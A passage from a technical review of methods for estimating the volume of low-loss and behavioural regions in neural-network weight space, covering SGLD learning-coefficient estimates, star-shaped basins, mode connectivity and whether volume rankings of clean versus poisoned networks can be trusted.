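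$$\hat\lambda=\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big),$$

where w* is the anchor. In the usual notation, β is the product of the number of training examples and an inverse temperature.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) supplies the points. It repeats the update

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\big(\beta\nabla L(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\big)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi,$$

where ε is the step size, ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian random numbers, and ∇L is the slope of the loss on a small batch of data. The term with γ is again a spring to the anchor, this time with a fixed stiffness. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers often depart from the value of β that theory recommends because the sampler behaves better at other values.

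The exponent alone doesn't determine the volume, because the factor A is still unknown. At a threshold of 0.01, the region for the loss 100w⁴ is 0.2 wide and the region for 0.01w² is 2 wide, even though the first loss has the smaller exponent (¼ against ½), which suggests a flatter minimum. The first region is wider only when the threshold is below one millionth. Scherlis and Belrose give this as a reason for measuring V(c) itself, since they want to compare unrelated networks at the same threshold.

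Estimates of $\hat\lambda$ at a series of β values, rather than at just one, would give a volume. The integral is known at β = 0, where only the spring acts. From there, the logarithm of the loss-weighted volume falls by $\hat\lambda/\beta$ per unit of β. Adding up this decline is thermodynamic integration again, with the loss gradually switched on instead of the spring switched off.

### How accurate Langevin samplers are

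The acceptance rules in the spring method and in sequential Monte Carlo preserve the target distribution exactly. SGLD accepts every step, which saves computation but makes the sampled distribution depend on the step size. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) shows that part of the resulting error remains at every batch size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of the resulting bias in the learning coefficient as an open problem.

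Proofs that SGLD converges usually assume that the slope of the loss grows no faster than the distance from some point. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that this assumption fails even for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. SGLD can diverge on a loss of w⁴, for example. With β = 1, a step size of 0.01 and no spring, an update from w = 15 moves the weight by −67.5 before noise, to −52.5, and the next update takes it past 2,800.

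With no theorem to rely on, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which they could calculate the exact coefficient. Every sampler was right on average at some step sizes, but with plain SGLD, many runs diverged at those step sizes. SGLD with RMSProp, which rescales each weight's steps using a running average of its squared gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Scherlis and Belrose preconditioned their probe with the same kind of average, Adam's second moment.

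Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on a small language model, where the exact answer is unknown. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly and returned no number. Plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate value with no obvious warning.

Large errors can occur with only two weights. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, developed an algorithm for the exact coefficient of such models. They compared it with SGLD on networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, with two adjustable numbers in total. These are the results for networks that square the values between layers:

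| Layers | Exact coefficient | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75% |

SGLD's estimates were also too low in every other case that finished. They ranked the networks in this table correctly, but not all the networks in the study. For example, the exact coefficient is 0.188 for a two-layer network that cubes and 0.150 for one that takes the fourth power, but SGLD gave 0.081 and 0.093, which reverses their order.

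Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one setting for all the networks and note that the method is sensitive to this choice. The walks were probably too short. With 10,000 steps and a step size of 10⁻⁵, the noise alone moves a weight by about 0.3, while the spring would allow about 1. In the deeper networks the loss stays almost flat for some distance around the anchor, so a short walk covers little of the rise that determines the coefficient.

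The choice of spring also affects the estimate, especially if the anchor is not a minimum. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates that when the loss is a slope with no curvature, the usual estimate is negative, and doubling the width that the spring allows quadruples the estimate's magnitude. Researchers who follow the coefficient during training measure it at many anchors that are not minima.

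An alternative estimator multiplies the variance of the loss by β², and doesn't need the loss at the anchor. But the loss also varies from batch to batch, even when the weights stay the same. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, Cai found that this noise made up 77.5% of the measured variance at one stage of training. With the noise removed, the estimate rose late in training in all five runs, while the uncorrected estimate fell. This correction improves the measurement of the loss, but doesn't help if the walk sampled the wrong places.

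### When a walker misses part of the region

A sampler with an exact acceptance rule can still give a wrong volume with no visible sign of error. Suppose a walker starts in a chamber of the region and finds the exit once in 10¹² steps on average. In a run of 10¹⁰ steps, the length used for the sphere packings, it has about a 1% chance of leaving. If it stays, its average squared distance settles, the statistical error becomes small, and the result is the volume of the chamber, not the whole region. A rule that stops the calculation when the statistical error falls below 5% would not detect the problem.

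Running several walks helps only if they start in different places. Langevin estimates usually start every walk at the anchor, so all of them can miss the same distant part of the region. Bae and Jeong ran two separate sets of particles at each distance, but both started from the same distribution. Pakman and colleagues' walks through weight space also have to mix.

The probe has the advantage that Markov's inequality makes a large overestimate extremely unlikely, even when the sample misses most of the volume. Thermodynamic integration lacks this guarantee when its walks haven't mixed. Sequential Monte Carlo has it if the researcher fixes the stages in advance, because the product of factors is then an unbiased estimate. Bae and Jeong adapt the stages to the particles, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their results.

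Scherlis and Belrose compare their probe with SGLD mainly on speed. Their probe needs few samples, whereas SGLD takes many passes through the training data to settle. The evidence on accuracy is indirect. They suspect that their own method causes their results to conflict with published learning coefficients, but SGLD can also underestimate the coefficient, so it may account for part of the conflict.

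A direct test would use both methods to estimate the same quantity for the same network, such as the average in Bae and Jeong's formula at one distance. With fixed stages, both estimates would be probable lower bounds, so the larger would be better. Networks with about 2,500 weights are small enough for this test.

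## Are the regions star-shaped?

A random-direction probe stops where it first exits the region, so it misses everything outside the star domain around the anchor, which is the set of points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without leaving the region. A walker that stays inside the region can go around bends and reach points the probe misses. The clearest evidence on how much a probe can miss comes from coupled oscillators, where researchers can check the answer in other ways.

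### Oscillators on a ring

Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, simulated a ring of identical oscillators, each of which adjusts its phase (its position on a circle) towards the phases of its two neighbours. The ring can settle into a twisted state, in which the phase advances by the same amount from each oscillator to the next and completes q full turns around the ring. With 83 oscillators, 41 of these states are stable, from q = −20 to q = 20.

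To measure the basin of attraction of each twisted state, the two researchers moved outwards from it in small steps along 1,000 random directions until the ring no longer returned to that state. The exit distances varied little with direction, so each basin looked compact and nearly round. They also started the ring from millions of random states and recorded how far each one was from the twisted state that the ring settled into. These distances were much larger than the exit distances, and the two sets hardly overlapped. Boxes built from the average exit distances of all the basins cover only about one part in 10³⁴ of the state space.

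A plain cube would give much the same result, so that figure does not prove that the shape is complicated. A ray in a random direction from the centre of an 83-dimensional cube reaches a face when its largest coordinate does. At that point, the root-mean-square coordinate is typically only 38% of the distance from the centre to a face. The same recipe would therefore give a box 38% as wide as the cube, with about 10⁻³⁵ of its volume. A cube is convex, so none of it lies beyond the point where a ray first exits. The missing volume is in the corners, where random directions rarely point.

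Zhang and Strogatz followed 100 rays from the state in which all phases are equal, until each phase could have moved by up to half a turn. None of the rays stayed inside the basin all the way, but at every distance some of them were inside. Rays that had left the basin often re-entered it further out, which can't happen if the basin is star-shaped around that state. They call such basins octopus-like, with a small head around the attractor and nearly all the volume in long tentacles.

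They also give a counting argument for why such basins should be common. Suppose the state space has n dimensions and a width of L in each, and every basin fits inside a box of width ℓ. Each box covers at most $(\ell/L)^n$ of the space, so filling it takes at least

$$\left(\frac{L}{\ell}\right)^n$$

basins. This number grows exponentially with n, whereas the number of twisted states grows only in proportion to n. For 41 boxes to fill an 83-dimensional space, they would have to be at least 96% as wide as the space itself. Some basins must therefore stretch almost all the way across. They could do so as broad bodies without tentacles, but Zhang and Strogatz expect tentacles because these are the least constrained way to fill the space.

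### Groisman's theorems

Groisman proved a version of this picture for a slightly different ring, in which the pull between neighbours keeps getting stronger until they are half a turn apart. In the original model it weakens beyond a quarter of a turn, and whether the geometric results hold there is still open. For a large number n of oscillators and a twisted state with few turns, the typical distances are

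$$\text{first exit}\approx\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln n}},\qquad \text{points of the basin}\approx\frac{\pi}{\sqrt3}\sqrt n\approx1.814\sqrt n .$$

With a million oscillators, a typical ray leaves the basin at a distance of about 423, while nearly all the basin's volume is about 1,814 from the ray's starting point. The gap alone is again weak evidence about whether the basin is star-shaped, since a cube with a half-width of π is star-shaped and its corresponding distances are about 598 and 1,814.

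Groisman also proved that a ray of infinite length enters every basin infinitely often. This too is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges, because a ray that keeps wrapping around a space will repeatedly enter any sizeable part of it.

A theorem about the shortest straight line from a twisted state to a random state is more informative. No phase moves by more than half a turn along this line, yet with a million oscillators it crosses about 250,000 basin boundaries. Exceptions are so rare that this must also hold for nearly all the points in a single basin. For the basin with q = 0, which fills about 0.14% of the space, Groisman's bound implies that less than one part in 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ of the basin's volume can be reached along such a line without leaving the basin.

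However, these tentacles exist only because phases lie on a circle. In this model, a state belongs to the basin of q if the phase differences between neighbours, each between minus half a turn and half a turn, add up to q turns. If we recorded how many full turns each phase had made, as well as its position on the circle, these states would form a convex set. In a ring of a million, oscillators on opposite sides typically differ by around 100 turns, so dropping the full turns folds that set over itself many times. A network's weights don't wrap around, so a low-loss region can't get tentacles in this way.

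Groisman also warns that numerical evidence for tangled basins can be misleading. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani found that standard optimizers assign many starting points in sphere packings to the wrong basin, which makes smooth basins look like fractals.

### A compact basin

High-dimensional basins don't always have tentacles. In *Rare but stable*, Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti (2026) studied a model of swarmalators, oscillators that also move around in space, in which every swarmalator influences every other. They found many stable patterns that random starts almost never reach. They then gave these patterns random kicks of increasing size and checked whether the patterns returned.

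For swarmalators, the probability of return fell to zero beyond a certain kick size, so their basins appear to be compact cores. On a ring of ordinary oscillators, the probability stayed above zero even for the largest kicks. Half of the distant points that returned were so close to a boundary that a small second kick sent them to a different twisted state, which suggests that the basins' tentacles are thin. Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues attribute the difference between the two systems to their coupling, since distant states can reach a pattern through local rearrangements only on a ring with local coupling.

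This doesn't contradict the counting argument, which applies only to basins that fill the state space. None of a million random starts led to the hidden patterns, so other outcomes fill almost all of the space. The patterns are also only neutrally stable, so many small changes lead to a slightly different pattern that is just as stable. No finite number of kicks can rule out a sufficiently thin tentacle.

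These results are about basins of attraction and may not hold for low-loss regions. Basins of attraction together fill the whole space, so if there are few attractors, some basins must extend far. The region below a loss threshold need not fill weight space. Its shape depends on the network, so evidence about it has to come from networks.

### Curved paths between trained networks

If researchers train the same architecture twice from different random weights, the loss usually rises steeply along the straight line between the two trained networks. In 2018, two groups found paths that avoid this rise, a phenomenon called mode connectivity. *Numerical Exploration of Training Loss Level-Sets in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how Garipov and colleagues connected pairs of networks by paths made of a few straight pieces, along which the training loss stayed nearly the same. *Model Merging*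 (2026) reports that Draxler and colleagues independently found paths that were essentially flat in both training and test loss.

A low-loss region is generally not star-shaped around an ordinary trained network. The two networks are in the same region because a low-loss path connects them, but the straight line between them leaves the region where it crosses the barrier.

Theory also supports connectedness in some cases. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) proves that, in sufficiently large feed-forward networks, the set of parameters with loss below any given threshold is connected. The proof assumes that each unit's output can take any value and either always rises or always falls as its input increases. This excludes the ordinary rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns zero for every negative input. *Model Merging* describes a related result for networks with a single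 layer of ReLUs, whose low-loss regions become connected as the layer grows, but notes that this is not a general theorem for deep networks.

None of these results gives a volume, because a path has no volume and the region around it could be wide or extremely narrow.

### Swapped and rescaled units

Many of these paths come from symmetries, changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes low-loss regions as wide connected valleys instead of separate basins, and attributes these valleys to the symmetries of swapping hidden units and of rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses symmetries to count the connected pieces of the set of minima and to explain why two minima are often connected.

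Swapping units can produce a connected region that isn't star-shaped, as in a small network with two ReLU units. Unit A has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and unit B has incoming and outgoing weights of −1, so together they return their input unchanged. Halfway along the straight line from this network to the one with A and B swapped, all four weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input.

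If the network also has a spare unit C, with an outgoing weight of zero, there is a way around:

1. Change C's incoming weight until it equals A's. The output stays the same, because nothing leaves C yet.
2. Gradually move A's outgoing weight over to C. The two units compute the same thing, so their total contribution stays constant.
3. Unit A is now spare. Copy B into it in the same way, and then copy C into B's old place.

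Each step is a straight line along which the output never changes. The swapped network is therefore in the same connected region as the original at any threshold, even though networks partway along the direct line between them fail completely.

The number of swapped copies gives an idea of the missing volume. A layer of 512 hidden units can be ordered in 512 factorial ways, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶. Swapping coordinates preserves volume, so the star domain around each copy is the same size. If these star domains don't overlap, the whole low-loss region is at least 1,166 orders of magnitude larger than the local volume. This is a modest difference for a large network. In a digit classifier with one such layer and about 407,000 weights, making a region 0.7% wider in every direction increases its volume by about the same factor.

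### The search for a star centre

A region can be a star domain around one anchor but not around another. In a region shaped like a plus sign, straight lines from the centre reach every point, but lines from the tip of one arm reach little of the arms at right angles to it.

Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues looked for such a centre in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024). They conjectured that the solutions found by stochastic gradient descent form a star domain once each network's hidden units are reordered to match the centre's. An earlier conjecture was that the solutions form a convex set after reordering, but this seems to require very wide networks.

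Their algorithm, Starlight, trains a candidate centre, which they call a star model:

1. Train up to 50 ordinary networks independently.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, reorder the hidden units of these networks to match the candidate as closely as possible.
3. At each training step, choose one of the networks and a random point on the straight line between it and the candidate.
4. Adjust the candidate to lower the loss at that point.

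They then tested the star model on new networks that had played no part in the search. The barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line exceeds a straight-line interpolation between the losses at its ends. For these tests, the results include:

| Images | Architecture | Loss of ordinary network | Loss of star model | Barrier between two ordinary networks | Barrier between star model and new network |
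|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.001 | 0.157 | 4.634 | 1.729 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 2.905 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.711 | 1.380 | 5.948 | 2.794 |

At the usual threshold of 0.1, straight lines between ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 leave the region, even after reordering, while lines from the star model typically stay inside. For the other three rows, the barriers from the star model are far above 0.1, and the DenseNet star model is itself outside the region because its loss is 0.157.

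Barriers are much lower in wide networks. For residual networks eight times the normal width, the barrier was about 0.012 between ordinary networks and about 0.004 from the star model. At a threshold of 0.1, even an ordinary anchor of that width would have a clear line to other solutions after reordering.

Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is unproven and that many barriers are well above zero. They note that barriers were still falling when they stopped at 50 source networks, so a longer search might find a better centre. But even a perfect centre would be weak evidence about a probe, which starts from an ordinary trained network. Star models are found by a special search, and according to Sonthalia and colleagues most solutions are not star models. A probe also moves through the original weight space, where copies that have not been reordered remain behind barriers.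 And clear lines to a few trained networks don't imply clear lines to most of the volume, since trained networks may be unusual points of the region.

### The same region from two anchors

There is a simple model in which theory can determine what each anchor reaches. Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, studied a classifier with a single layer of N weights on a sphere. It has to satisfy αN random constraints of the form

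$$W\cdot\xi\ge\kappa\sqrt N ,$$

where ξ is a random pattern and κ is the required margin. When κ is negative, each constraint cuts a cap smaller than a hemisphere from the sphere, so the set of solutions is not convex. The shortest arcs on the sphere take the place of straight lines.

When there are few constraints per weight, nearly all solutions can be joined to a small group of solutions with unusually high margins, called the kernel, by arcs that stay inside the solution set. For κ = −0.5 and one constraint per weight, solutions with a margin of at least about −0.17 belong to the kernel. The solution set is therefore star-shaped, except for a vanishing share of its volume.

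There is always a barrier between two typical solutions, meaning solutions drawn uniformly from the whole set. Typical solutions make up nearly all of the volume, so a probe from one of them misses almost the entire set, whereas the star domain around a kernel solution includes almost all of it. This analysis counts only solutions that satisfy every constraint, and a threshold that tolerated a few violations would remove the smallest barriers.

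Gradient descent favours solutions with higher margins than typical ones. Annesi and colleagues found no barriers between independently trained solutions in the regime with few constraints. Those solutions may still lie outside the kernel, because solutions with intermediate margins also have clear arcs to one another but not to typical solutions. A researcher who tested only arcs between these intermediate solutions would conclude that the region is convex, although barriers separate them from most of its volume.

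As the number of constraints increases, barriers appear even on paths to the highest-margin solutions, and the solution set is no longer star-shaped. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) measures training error along paths between sampled solutions and also concludes that the solution set is star-shaped when a network has many more weights than it needs. For larger networks, the position of the anchor may therefore matter as much as the shape of the region.

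### Are behavioural regions better?

Scherlis and Belrose measure behavioural regions partly because they expect these to be more compact than low-loss regions and closer to star domains. They did not measure whether this is true, but the examples above allow a partial test.

The expectation is reasonable for networks that compute different functions. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 3% of images, and on those images the first is nearly certain of its answer while the second gives that answer a probability of 1%. The divergence is about 4.6 nats on each of these images and 0.14 nats averaged over all images, which is 14 times the usual threshold of 0.01. Both networks can be in the same low-loss region, but the second is far outside the behavioural region of the first. A behavioural threshold therefore excludes much of what mode connectivity adds to the low-loss region.

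Defining the region by behaviour doesn't remove symmetries. Swapped and rescaled networks have exactly zero divergence from the anchor, so they belong to its behavioural region at every threshold, as does the whole path through the spare unit. The behavioural region of that small network is not a star domain either.

A stricter threshold can make the problem worse. In the two-weight network whose output depends only on the product of the weights, if the anchor is (1, 1) and the product may vary by up to δ, the allowed band has a width proportional to δ. Because the band curves, a straight line from the anchor can stay inside it only for a distance proportional to √δ. The star domain's area is therefore proportional to δ√δ, while the Gaussian measure of the whole band is proportional to δ. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the star domain's share of the region ten times smaller.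 Each unit in a layer of 512 ReLUs allows a similar rescaling, so if each had the same effect, the share would fall by 512 orders of magnitude.

Still, these losses are small compared with the error from sampling. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the ordinary estimate falls short of the star domain's own volume by millions of orders of magnitude. If symmetries were the only reason a behavioural region had volume beyond the first exit, sampling would be the more serious problem. But nobody knows how much volume belongs to other networks that behave like the anchor and aren't swapped or rescaled copies of it.

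### Following a ray past its first exit

The most direct check is to keep going. In the one-weight example with the loss $(w^2-1)^2$, an anchor at 1 and a threshold of 0.1, a walk to the left leaves the region after 0.17. It enters the second piece at a distance of 1.83 and leaves it at 2.15. In general, if a ray is inside the region from distance $a_j$ to distance $b_j$ on its j-th visit, the total volume is

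$$V_{\text{region}}=\omega_n\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\big(b_j^{\,n}-a_j^{\,n}\big)\Big].$$

Along each ray, the first interval inside the region starts at distance zero and gives the usual estimate of the star domain's volume. Any later intervals add the volume outside the star domain. In a network with a million weights, if even one ray in 1,000 re-entered the region at twice the typical first-exit distance, the estimate would rise by about 301,000 orders of magnitude.

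Checking whether a line re-enters the region after leaving it takes little extra computation when researchers already evaluate the loss at fixed steps. Fan and colleagues, for example, evaluated points beyond the exit on each line. Fixed steps can miss a short re-entry, though, and a binary search doesn't test for re-entry at all.

Random rays probably don't often re-enter the basin after leaving it. In the plots by Chen and colleagues, language models rapidly lose all their capabilities outside the basin. But even if none of 1,000 rays re-enters, up to about 0.3% of directions might, and those directions could contain nearly all of the basin's volume.

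The swapped copies show how weak this test is, because we know they exist. Suppose a ball of good networks surrounds a copy, and the copy is ten times the ball's radius away from the anchor. With a million weights, only about one direction in 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ hits the ball, and 10¹'¹⁶⁶ copies hardly improve the odds. The test would find no re-entry, although the region has at least 10¹'¹⁶⁶ parts beyond the first exit.

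A ray searches only one dimension, and searching more dimensions at once makes it easier to hit a small target. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) reports experiments that restricted training to a random subspace of weight space. The probability of reaching a given loss was close to zero for subspaces with few dimensions, then jumped to nearly one above a certain number of dimensions.

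Another test is to measure the share of directions that are inside the region at each distance. In a star domain this share cannot rise with distance, because a ray that has left the region never re-enters it. The smoothed version that Bae and Jeong measured rose again when the labels were random, so the loss must fall again along some directions. But the training accuracy did not recover, so the rise doesn't show that rays re-enter the set of networks that fit the data.

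A more sensitive test than sending rays out from the anchor is to sample points inside the region and check whether the straight line from each point back to the anchor stays inside. Sampled points can come from thin or distant parts of the region that random rays would never hit. If the points are uniformly distributed, the fraction whose lines stay inside estimates the star domain's share of the region's volume. *Numerical Exploration of Training Loss Level-Sets in Deep Neural Networks* describes another way to get points, which starts from one network and follows a surface of constant loss, but those points would not be uniformly distributed.

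The reverse test can't measure the star domain's share of the region if that share is very small. If none of 1,000 uniform points has a clear line to the anchor, the region is probably at least 300 times larger than the star domain, but it could be thousands of orders of magnitude larger. The test also misses any parts of the region that the sampler never reaches.

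## Do the errors cancel when two networks are compared?

For most papers that use random-direction probes, it is enough to know which of two networks has the larger region. Even large errors don't change the order if both estimates are too low by about the same factor. Whether the factors are similar depends on the shapes of the two regions.

### When the errors cancel

If one region is an enlarged copy of the other, c times as wide in every direction from its anchor, every first-exit distance is c times as long. Every term in the average is therefore $c^n$ times as large, and so is the true volume. If a researcher probes both regions along the same directions, the ratio of the estimates is exactly right, even with a single direction. This holds for any star domain, not just ellipsoids.

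If the researcher draws separate directions for each region, the two log-estimates still fall short by the same amount on average, but their random errors no longer cancel. For the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with half of its semi-axes 1 and half 10, estimates from 500 directions typically vary by about 4 orders of magnitude from one repetition to the next. A copy that is 1% wider in every direction has a volume 4.3 orders of magnitude larger, so separate draws could easily make the larger region look smaller.

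The errors may nearly cancel when the two networks are checkpoints from one training run. For the language model Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found that the ordinary and preconditioned estimates fell in parallel during training. The preconditioner therefore removed about the same amount of the shortfall at each checkpoint, but the remaining shortfall may have varied.

### A ranking that comes out backwards

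Now compare two regions of different shapes, again with n = 1,000. Region A is a ball of radius 2. Region B is the ellipsoid with half of its semi-axes 1 and half 10. Volumes in this table are multiples of the volume of the unit ball:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical first-exit distance | 2 | 1.41 |
| Volume implied by a typical direction | 10³⁰¹ | 10¹⁴⁸ |
| Radius of a ball with the same volume | 2 | 3.16 |
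| True volume | 10³⁰¹ | 10⁵⁰⁰ |

A typical direction makes A look larger than B by about 153 orders of magnitude, but B's volume is larger by about 199 orders of magnitude. B extends further than A in only about one direction in 10³⁵, so a researcher could find that A extends further in every direction tested and wrongly conclude that A has the larger volume.

### How similar the shapes must be

For ellipsoids there is an exact condition. Let h be the typical first-exit distance, which is the square root of the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes. Let g be the geometric mean of the semi-axes, which is the radius of a ball with the same volume. The ratio g/h is 1 for a ball and grows as the semi-axes become more unequal. For two regions,

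$$\frac{V_1}{V_2}=\left(\frac{g_1}{g_2}\right)^{n}=\left(\frac{h_1}{h_2}\right)^{n}\left(\frac{g_1/h_1}{g_2/h_2}\right)^{n}.$$

A probe measures the factor with $h_1/h_2$ and misses the other one. The errors cancel if g/h is the same for both regions. If it isn't, and the probe ranks region 1 above region 2, the ranking is right only if

$$\frac{g_2/h_2}{g_1/h_1}<\frac{h_1}{h_2}.$$

For A and B, the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 1.42, so the ranking is wrong.

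Even when two basins' estimated volumes differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, a small difference in shape could reverse the ranking. If the SVHN networks of Huang and colleagues had about 270,000 weights, the gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude between the good and poisoned networks corresponds to an $h_1/h_2$ of 1.09. The ranking would then be wrong if g/h were more than 9% higher for the poisoned network.

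A small change in the spread of the curvatures is enough to produce such a difference. If the logarithms of a network's curvatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, g/h is about 3.8. In a second network whose standard deviation is 3.2% larger, g/h is 9% higher.

### Why repeated runs agree

The estimate for region A is 10³⁰¹ every time, while the estimate for region B is typically about 10¹⁶⁹ with 50 directions and 10¹⁷⁷ with 500. A leads by about 132 orders of magnitude with 50 directions and 124 with 500. The ranking would reverse with about 10⁵⁷ directions, but it looks secure by ordinary statistical standards because the lead is some 30 times the variation between repetitions.

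Fan and colleagues rely partly on this kind of agreement between results from 50 and 500 directions. They also compared MNIST networks trained on 60 and on 60,000 images, measuring the loss on the 60 images in both cases. The longest, average and shortest distances were all greater for the networks trained on 60 images. These results are good evidence about typical directions, but region A would also have greater distances than region B on all three measures.

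Chatterjee and Diaconis give a simple example in which nearly every sample gives the same wrong answer. Numbers are drawn uniformly from 1 to a million, and each has a weight of ½ except the last, which has a weight of about 500,000. The true average weight is 1. A run of 500 draws has only a 0.05% chance of including the last number, so nearly every run gives an average of exactly ½. The measured variance is then zero and no draw dominates the total, even though the estimate is half the true average. A volume estimate can miss nearly all of the volume in the same way.

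### Choices that favour one network

A preconditioner can improve individual estimates but make a comparison less accurate if it works better for one network than the other. For example, we can pair each short axis of region B with a long one, then rotate a copy of B so that each pair lies at 45 degrees to the weight axes. The two regions have equal volumes, and the ordinary method underestimates both by about the same amount. A preconditioner based on the diagonal of the Hessian gives the exact volume of B but doesn't improve the estimate for the copy, so B appears about 350 orders of magnitude larger than the copy.

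Both results are still valid lower bounds, but knowing that one volume is at least 10⁵⁰⁰ and another at least 10¹⁴⁸ doesn't tell us which is larger. We would also need an upper bound on one of them, which a probe can't provide. Scherlis and Belrose knew that an overly sophisticated preconditioner might favour one anchor, so they always show the ordinary estimate as well.

Filter normalization raises a similar problem. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* argues that plain random directions can't be used to compare two minima, because a rescaled copy of a network would look different from the original. The paper also reports that sharpness correlates better with generalization error after filter normalization. That is a good reason to use filter normalization for prediction, but citing the better correlation as evidence for the volume hypothesis is circular, because the hypothesis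 assumes such a correlation.

Filter-normalized volumes also leave out the norms. If poisoned networks end training with larger weights than clean ones, the omission makes the poisoned networks' regions look too small by comparison. The missing term is easy to calculate from the saved weights, so researchers could report the ranking with and without it.

Using the same loss threshold for both networks may also be unfair. In a quadratic bowl, the first-exit distance depends on how far the threshold lies above the loss at the anchor. If two networks with 270,000 weights have identical curvatures but anchor losses of 0.001 and 0.02, then at a threshold of 0.1 the second network's region is 10% narrower and its volume is about 12,500 orders of magnitude smaller. This difference exceeds the minimum gap that Huang and colleagues found, yet both networks could classify every training example correctly.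 Raising the threshold to 1 would shrink the difference to about 1,100 orders of magnitude, so a gap that shrinks this much probably comes from the difference in anchor losses.

With a loss threshold, some networks may not qualify for the comparison. When Fan and colleagues trained on 60,000 SVHN images, only two networks reached a low enough loss in the time allowed, and the measured volumes were small and highly variable. They note that their method cannot handle networks that generalize well despite a high loss. Behavioural regions avoid this problem because the divergence is zero at every anchor, so every network qualifies.

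### Six checks for a published comparison

A reader can check a published ranking in six ways:

- See whether the ordinary and preconditioned estimates give the same order. For regions A and B they would not. Even if a preconditioner stretches each axis only by the square root of its length, the estimate for B rises to 10³⁸⁰, well above A's.
- Look for the share of the total that comes from the largest sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest 1% as a possible limit. If the share is much higher, the volumes themselves are unreliable, and the ranking depends on the two regions having similar shapes.
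- Compare networks trained from several random seeds. The difference between clean and poisoned networks should be larger than the differences within each group.
- Check that the order is the same at several thresholds. This can expose unequal losses at the anchors, but not a reversal like that of A and B. For a quadratic cost, a new threshold widens or narrows both regions by the same factor, so a wrong order stays wrong.
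- Compare the Hessian spectra (the full sets of eigenvalues) of both networks. The square of g/h is the arithmetic mean of the curvatures divided by their geometric mean. If any curvature is zero, the ratio is infinite, so researchers have to set a minimum and show that the result doesn't depend on it.
- Look for a test with an independent sampler on a smaller version of the networks.

The table shows three comparisons of clean and poisoned networks: the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on SVHN, the ConvNeXt that Scherlis and Belrose trained on CIFAR-10, and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Fan and colleagues.

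| Check | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt | MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order with a preconditioner | Unreported | Pass | Unreported |
| No dominant sample | Unreported | Fail | Fail |
| Several training seeds | Pass | Unreported | Pass, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 |
| Several thresholds | Pass | Partial | Unreported |
| Hessian spectra | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| Independent sampler | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |

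The ResNet-18 comparison would almost certainly fail the check for a dominant sample. With 270,000 weights, a distance 0.01% shorter than the longest adds only about two trillionths as much to the total as the longest does. Fan and colleagues accept this dominance and use the longest distance alone to approximate the log-volume. They varied the threshold, but in comparisons between networks trained on different amounts of data.

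For ConvNeXt, the dominant sample belonged to the clean network, so it widened the gap in the direction Scherlis and Belrose expected. It would be useful to know the ordinary ranking without that sample. The preconditioned ranking is better evidence, but the preconditioner came from gradients collected during training. The poisoned network's gradients included the poison term, so the preconditioner may have suited that network less well. The poisoned network also had the larger volume until about step 30,000, and without other seeds it is hard to know whether the final order is typical. The threshold check passed only partially because rounding errors spoiled the measurement at the lowest threshold.

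All three groups found smaller regions around poisoned networks, using different architectures and two kinds of cost function. This is good evidence that a typical first-exit distance is shorter in a poisoned network. It is weaker evidence about volume because nobody has compared the regions' shapes. For example, suppose a network has 270,000 weights and the same curvature along every axis. If 1% of the axes became 100 times as curved and the rest became 5% less curved, a typical first-exit distance would become 28% shorter. The estimated volume would fall by about 39,000 orders of magnitude, but the true volume would rise by about 280.

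Poisoning could plausibly have this effect. The wiggling-boundary argument of Huang and colleagues concerns random changes to the weights, which move them along every axis at once, including the steep ones. The argument would therefore hold even if only a small share of the axes were steep and the region were wide along the rest.

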